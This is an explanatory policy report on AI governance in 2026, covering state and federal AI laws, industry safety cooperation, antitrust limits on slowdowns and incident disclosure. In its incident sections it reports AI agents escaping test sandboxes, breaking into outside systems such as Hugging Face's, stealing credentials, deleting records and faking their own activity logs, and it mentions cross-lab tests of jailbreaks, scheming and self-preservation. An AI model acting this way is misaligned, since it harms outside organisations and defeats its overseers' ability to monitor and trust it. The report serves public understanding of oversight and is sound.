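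Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. Some developers came to accept the content of the state laws but opposed states making the rules. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

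Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on two federal versions. Their draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June, would override state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

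The FRONTIER Act would also require more disclosure than the laws it would displace. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the main differences:

- The federal government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.
- Large developers would need an independent audit every year and would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report.
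- The main duties would depend partly on spending. They would cover a company that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary temporarily restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to explain the order in writing, and the developer could challenge it in court. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which would rule out at least some uses of export controls like those imposed on Anthropic in June.

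Supporters of a single national rule point out that companies sell the same model in every state, so if each state required a different report, developers would spend time on paperwork that does nothing for safety. Adam Thierer warned Congress of more than 1,000 pending state AI bills and argued that California and New York should not set policy for the whole country (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Obernolte also wants to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. A federal regulator could also have access to intelligence and technical staff that few states can match.

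This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for the laws on frontier models. Most of the 1,000 bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. The duties also fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to send two similar reports. The objection that one state shouldn't decide for everybody is more serious, because so many leading developers are based in California. SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject, so California's legislators evidently see the benefit of uniform rules within the state.

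The best argument for state action is that the states have passed laws and Congress hasn't. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, argues that California's experience can provide evidence for a future federal law, but not if Congress blocks state laws first. States can also update their laws when Congress is deadlocked. A federal law that overrides state laws might be adequate in 2027 but badly out of date by 2029, and states would be unable to fill the gaps.

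As a compromise, Congress could set a floor instead of a ceiling. Suppose a federal law covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and one state covered those with more than $100 million. A ceiling would cancel the state's rule for the smaller companies, while a floor would let it stand. In November 2026 Trahan proposed such a floor for the FRONTIER Act, under which more protective state laws would survive. Somebody would have to decide which laws qualified, and that would be difficult if, for example, a state law covered more companies but imposed smaller fines.

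California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December, including AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit how fast companies can advance AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both but calls SB 27 much more aggressive. Legislators also want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from creating a new auditing duty of this kind, but Trahan's floor could allow it if it were more protective than the federal audit.

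## How do rival AI companies work together on safety, and what limits them?

An auditor working inside one AI company sees only that company's problems, but many weaknesses affect several companies. A trick that gets one company's model to ignore its safeguards may also work on other companies' models. The companies therefore have reason to warn one another, even though they compete for customers. The largest of them set up a permanent body for this in 2023.

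### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's director told Congress that it still had those six members in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, Mistral AI and all Chinese developers were not members.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be some way behind the leaders and still qualify.

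Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, had about 33 times as much in 2010. INPO also has chief executives on its board, whereas the AI companies mostly send policy directors to the Forum's board. The Forum's mandates are to identify good practices, support research and help people share information, but not to inspect its members.

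Its working groups cover biology, cyber risks, the security of models and safety frameworks. The biology group met outside experts every two months and published a scheme for deciding which test results a company should make public, share only with trusted experts or keep private. Other groups produced reports on how to set risk thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors. These publications can help a company that wants to test well, but members are free to ignore them.

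The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founding companies set up with several philanthropists. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. One grant helped the organisation SecureBio build a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics outside the Forum can also use the test.

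### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Companies share information voluntarily, and the agreement announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to member companies. Governments, outside researchers and other developers have no right to see what the members share.

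A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the channel to prepare guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

The update gives no count of the warnings members exchanged or the repairs that followed. The Forum could publish these totals, as NASA does for aviation safety reports, without helping attackers. Outsiders could then tell how often members use the channel.

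The best-known use of the channel is to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in violation of their terms of service. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had attributed more than 16 million interactions of this kind, made through over 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages about 670 interactions per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Companies have a better chance of noticing the pattern if they compare suspicious accounts.

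Meserole presents distillation as a safety problem because the copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. But copying also costs the American companies money, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would share a warning that helped only their rivals.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

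In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests. The testers used the interface through which paying customers connect their software to a model, so they could study how the models behaved but not their weights or training data.

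| | OpenAI tested Anthropic | Anthropic tested OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Behaviours | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming | Flattery, helping with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight |
| Good results | Claude was strong at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall |
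| Bad results | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests |

In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. The ranking therefore depends on whether the tester counts false answers or refusals. Testing by a rival is useful partly because the rival may choose a measure on which the developer's models do badly.

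OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, flattered users less, invented fewer facts and resisted misuse better. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so the tests probably contributed little to it. In October Anthropic released Petri, an automated testing tool, after using early versions of it to compare its models with OpenAI's. Researchers can now use Petri to run similar tests on many companies' models without arranging an exchange.

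OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second exchange in 2026. The first took place during a commercial dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Both companies had already released the models in the exchange, so the findings came too late to affect those releases. Testing a rival's unreleased model would be more useful for safety, but the tester would also learn what its competitor was about to launch, which could cause legal as well as commercial problems.

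### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the challenger to show first that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then explain its benefits, and the challenger can reply that they could have achieved them with less harm.

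Suppose developers A and B agree to exchange prompts that defeat their safeguards. A sends B 200 prompts that got A's model to help with a nerve agent, and B tries them on its own model. Both companies still choose their own prices, products and release dates, and customers get safer models. Anyone who challenged the agreement under antitrust law would have trouble showing any harm to competition. The companies can reduce the remaining legal risk by having lawyers remove launch dates and details of unreleased products from what they share.

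Suppose two rival AI companies, A and B, agree not to release their next models before 1 March, so that both can finish testing. A would otherwise have released its model on 1 December. Customers wait three months longer for a better product, and both companies face less pressure to cut the prices of their old ones. The agreement directly limits output, and a court might rule it illegal even if the companies sincerely wanted time for testing.

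AI companies that agreed to a delay could argue that it prevents disasters, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition and that the society should ask Congress for any exception. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different because a delay would protect bystanders as well as customers, but the risk would be large. A company that breaks antitrust law can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and victims can sue for three times their losses.

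An agreement to use the same test falls between these examples. If each company can release its model as soon as it is ready, the companies still compete to finish first. If they agree that nobody may release a model that fails, the test limits output, and the companies have to show that the test measures danger rather than protecting them from competitors.

The legally safest way for a company to delay a release is to decide alone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with inviting a rival to collude by describing its pricing plans on a call with investors. Rivals may jointly ask the government to impose a delay on all of them, because American competition law generally does not punish lobbying.

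### The call for a coordinated slowdown

These limits became a practical problem on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

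In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Current models show many of the faults that worry him, so researchers could use extra time to study and fix them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose to stop training.

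His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify it.

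The first step is meant to make the second credible. Releases are public, but leading developers already use stronger models in-house than they sell. If they agreed only to delay releases, they could keep competing in private, where they already use AI to help build new AI. The evaluators would therefore examine how a company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

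Other company leaders quickly supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but gave less detail. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, quotes Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that Altman promised this at the UN Security Council on 23 September and asked for national and international standards. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, all three men wanted government-backed oversight.

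As in the two-developer example, a promise to slow down doesn't remove the advantage of racing. The evaluators could reassure companies willing to wait for one another, but they could not stop a company that would rather race. By early December, the companies had not announced a joint limit on the pace of development.

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement among the companies rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. These include President Trump, who promised later that month never to stifle AI's growth, and competition from China. In British cyber tests, leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. If American companies slowed by a year and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans could lose that lead. They would lose less of it if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models,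 because a slowdown would also leave those developers with less to copy. Amodei says a coordinated plan could preserve the American lead, but preserving it through a delay as long as he wants seems to require either better protection against copying or Chinese participation.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports criticism that the two companies' plans are partly designed to entrench them against smaller rivals, and names Aidan Gomez, head of the developer Cohere, as a critic. A leading company can benefit from rules that slow everyone. But Anthropic also offered on its own to admit evaluators, which requires it to give up some secrecy and does not hold back Cohere.

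### Exemption or guidance?

Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Congress was already considering a smaller change in July 2026, when Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill to create a narrow exemption from competition law for AI companies sharing information about threats. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Senators also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

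Meserole, the Forum's director, asked only that the government say clearly what security information companies can share under existing competition and export law, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Distillation is a harder case than jailbreaks. Companies can exchange evidence about a suspicious account and each decide whether to close it, but if they agree to refuse service to a particular customer, that customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

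The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection, or whether existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption, so the law evidently doesn't prevent it, though it may make their lawyers cautious. But guidance cannot legalise an agreed slowdown that breaks the law, and an exemption limited to threat information wouldn't cover one either.

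*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". There are precedents for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Engineers from the three companies had met regularly to discuss the technology, and parts of that cooperation were legitimate.

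These cases are a reason to have a government official present when rival companies meet. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already allows for this. It gives companies a legal defence against competition claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises to meet a national defence need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies during the pandemic. An administration that wanted an AI slowdown could try the same approach without waiting for a new law, but it would have to justify the delay as a matter of national defence.

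### A standards authority run by the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint body to set safety standards before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

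Stan, citing The Information, reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The six companies that signed the White House accord also promised to meet regularly to discuss standards, which could overlap with this work.

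The AI companies' proposed authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is effective largely because the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, lets FINRA fine or expel members, and puts it under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies have not said what powers their authority would have. If a developer could leave without consequence, the authority would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies.

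Giving up federal oversight also weakens the authority's legal position. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix commission rates, normally a clear antitrust violation, because a federal regulator could review the rates. A private AI authority could not use that defence if it told members to delay a model. Stan adds that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, were among those who criticised self-regulation that month.

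The authority's voting rules would matter as much as its technical standards. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court later held that the leading steel company could be liable under competition law. If the AI authority gave votes only to its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could win votes without recruiting anyone, so smaller developers such as Cohere have good reason to ask whether they would get a vote.

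## When a model causes an incident or finds a dangerous weakness, who is told?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed a standards authority that would, among other things, set rules for reporting safety incidents. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or acts outside its permitted bounds in a way that could cause it. In summer 2026, four American developers disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Each company mostly decided for itself whom to tell and when.

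Models also find weaknesses in software and encryption that other people depend on. Disclosing a weakness before it is fixed can help attackers as much as defenders, so it needs different rules from incident reporting.

### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

On 16 July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

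The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, and the models went looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

- 26 May: Agents in a training run get onto the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team notices some unauthorised access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm about agents in a hacking test. The staff on call decide that they don't need to stop the test.
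- 5 July: Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and tell the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day.
- 7 July: The hacking tests resume.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents that have got online through another flaw in the same software break into Hugging Face.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.
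- 20 July: After a new alarm, OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because of its own break-in, and the companies realise that they are investigating the same event.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. But signs of trouble had been present inside the company for eight weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not understand in early July how the agents were communicating with each other, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A law requiring companies to report what they know would have done little here until the right people at OpenAI were aware of the problem.

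OpenAI's first announcement was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. Mission Local reports that in early September Reuters linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour but had agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI handled the incident, so the public has only the company's account of who knew what in May and June.

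### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. The company began the review on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 real systems installed malicious software that Claude had put online.

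All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the other developers concerned before the end of the month. The public heard about those developers' cases over the following seven weeks.

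| Case | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Its own alarm, then a conversation with Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Its own search, by 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta, one incident | Irregular, in late July | 5 August, from Meta |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | A further search, in August | 9 September, from Anthropic |
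| Google, three incidents | Irregular, in late July | 18 September, after a newspaper investigation |

Meta announced that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, which it didn't name. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the statement "very brief and vague". Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full account once it had finished investigating.

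Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think it had to tell the public. Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal found out about them.

Google had some reasons to treat the matter as closed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) says that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real, and it reportedly retrieved no information. Google contacted the companies, and Irregular fixed its tests. But incidents that do little damage are often the most useful to share, which is why aviation regulators work hard to collect reports of them. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had published its own.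 If OpenAI had treated its incidents as closed, as Google did, the fault at Irregular might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents are mainly evidence about a supplier, because they share one cause, a badly configured test. If four companies had independently lost control of their models, that would be alarming evidence about the models. The argument is fair for Irregular's tests, but it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal.

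Anthropic also came to blame its models more. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of one incident with stronger clues that the targets were real. The model, Mythos 5, usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The September report also disclosed that another model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned. A quick first report can warn others, but someone needs to require a follow-up because the first may be wrong or incomplete.

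Governments learned of these events in different ways. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Anthropic's July report mentions notifying Irregular and the affected organisations, but no government. A US senator wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's incident on 7 August, relying on Meta's public statement and press reports (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

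### Which laws would have required a report?

California, New York and the EU all require developers to report some incidents to officials.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in specified circumstances, or certain kinds of deception by a model | The same | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
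| How soon? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days for a first report, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What does the public see? | An annual summary without names | An annual summary | Usually nothing |

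SB 53 probably covered none of the 2026 cases. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

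The Hugging Face case comes closest. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception easier to argue, though a lawyer would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But on 10 August, before METR released its findings, a California official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". To apply the law, officials and companies must therefore answer questions that often only an investigation can settle, even though a report is meant to start that investigation.

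New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its definition of an incident is the same. Illinois copied the definition too.

The EU's rules are broader. Under the Code, a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious breach, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July to send a first report on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic until about 29 July to report its three incidents. Google, which also signed the Code, would have had until early August. Meta did not sign, so it has only the Act's vaguer deadline. All four could invoke the Act's exemption for tests of unreleased models. OpenAI would have the weakest case because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, already had customers. Google could also argue that a break-in that took no data was not serious.

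Even a reporting duty that covered every case would have left gaps. The reports go to officials, so the organisations that Claude had entered unnoticed would still have depended on Anthropic to tell them. The reports are also largely confidential. If SB 53 had applied to Google, California would have known by mid-August, but the public would still have had to wait for The Wall Street Journal to report it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

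Under one proposal, developers would report events that change what is known about the risks, such as a loss of control or a sign of unexpected ability, even if nobody is hurt. A company could send a brief notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency. Officials would have the power to investigate and update the definition of an incident as they learn more. OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier and stricter bill, has also asked the state to strengthen its AI law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

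A broader definition still needs a limit. In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. It flagged 9.2 million for closer examination and found no serious incident beyond the four it already knew about. Requiring a report for every suspicious transcript would make those four hard to find. It would be more practical to require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, since that rule would cover all the break-ins in the table and wouldn't depend on what the model intended.

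A duty to report incidents also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies submit some information anonymously. Regulators could also require developers to search their test records every few months, and treat companies that find and report their own mistakes more leniently than those that get caught.

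NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, including how to report them, according to SecurityWeek. The practices are voluntary, so a company in Google's position could ignore them.

### Telling the maker first

If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, announcing it immediately would help attackers, who can often exploit a flaw faster than the software's maker can fix it. Security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish the details once users can install it. Many researchers set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway. Without a deadline, the maker could leave its customers exposed indefinitely to avoid trouble and embarrassment.

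OpenAI followed this practice with JFrog, whose software its agents had exploited. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July, and that by 28 July JFrog had released an update and credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Three weeks is quick for the software industry. But within days of the first report, OpenAI's agents had started using another unknown flaw in the same product, so even a quick repair can come too late when a model is searching for flaws.

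Suppose a model finds 200 flaws in a program whose volunteers can repair ten a week. Repairing them all would take 20 weeks, so about 70 would remain when a 90-day disclosure deadline ran out. Publishing those flaws would endanger users, but extending the deadline would leave more time for somebody else's model to find them. Finding more flaws is therefore of limited use unless the volunteers also get help with repairs.

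Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos in April, tries to deal with this by giving defenders the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for a general release, so it chose a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. A member that makes software can use Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own products without telling anyone else. This is faster than waiting for an outsider's report, and the company doesn't have to share a list of unrepaired flaws.

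The drawback is that Anthropic decides who gets protected first. Starting with large companies makes sense because they can repair software that millions of people use, but a small hospital supplier or a volunteer project may have equally dangerous flaws and nobody to look for them. Members also gain an advantage over competitors outside the group. Everyone outside the group may have only a few months to repair the same flaws before freely available models catch up with Mythos. The June export controls showed that a government can also interrupt defenders' access without warning.

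A public body could spread the benefits more widely. President Trump's June executive order provided for a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In principle, a clearinghouse can notice when several companies' models have found the same flaw, identify every product that contains it and decide which repairs are most urgent. No single developer has the information to do that. But sorting through thousands of machine-generated reports takes skilled people, and the clearinghouse received no new money to hire them.

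A government that receives reports of flaws may also want to exploit those flaws itself. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The agency had reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years when its hacking tools leaked in 2017. Within weeks, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The case supports telling makers early, although a repair protects only those who install it. Companies would find it easier to trust a clearinghouse that had to pass every report to the maker by a fixed date.

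### Weaknesses in encryption

Coordinated disclosure works less well for encryption, because an encryption method may have no single maker. The same method can protect bank transfers, medical records and software updates in thousands of products. If somebody finds a weakness in it, standards bodies have to choose a replacement, manufacturers have to adopt it and users have to upgrade, which can take years. Even after the upgrade, an attacker who stored messages encrypted with the old method can still read them.

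When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026, the companies told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

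In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Outsiders can't check the claim about the threat to the public without details that the companies have good reason to withhold.

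The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so if Americans stop looking, they may be the last to learn of them.

The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would find the same weakness. Suppose replacing a method takes five years, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone else finds the weakness. The chance that nobody else finds it before the replacement is finished is 0.8^5, or about one in three. In that case, starting the replacement immediately matters more than guarding the secret. If the annual chance were 2 percent, the secret would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting five years,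 and a quiet, orderly replacement would be much safer.

In 1974, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful new way to attack encryption systems. They made their design resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered it around 1990. The secrecy may have protected American codebreaking for 16 years, but during that time other designers published systems that the method could break. A similar secret seems unlikely to last as long today, now that several companies and countries have models capable of mathematical research.

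The NSA's request covers both who can read a finding and whether the research continues, and these questions need different answers. Restricting who can read a finding limits the immediate danger, and the companies have already done that. Stopping the research would also prevent defenders from learning which systems they need to replace. The case for a pause is strongest if the companies cannot keep their findings secure, which is a reasonable worry after a summer in which their models broke out of tests. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it could use some of the same weaknesses to read foreign messages. A standards body such as NIST does not have that conflict, and it could tell users to abandon a method by a certain date without explaining how to break it.

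### Why companies underinvest in a joint response

These cases involved a lot of improvisation, as *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) predicted. The paper argues that developers' safety frameworks focus on preventing failures and contain little guidance on how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure should respond together when prevention fails.

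Mengesha attributes this to incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies pays for staff, monitoring and drills, and may have to slow its own work, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a shared emergency team would cost $10 million a year and save each of five developers $4 million in expected losses. If they split the bill, each pays $2 million to save $4 million. But if one refuses and the other four pay $2.5 million each, the one that refused still saves $4 million. Each company would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay, so the team may never be created. The companies also don't count the public's savings, which might be much larger.

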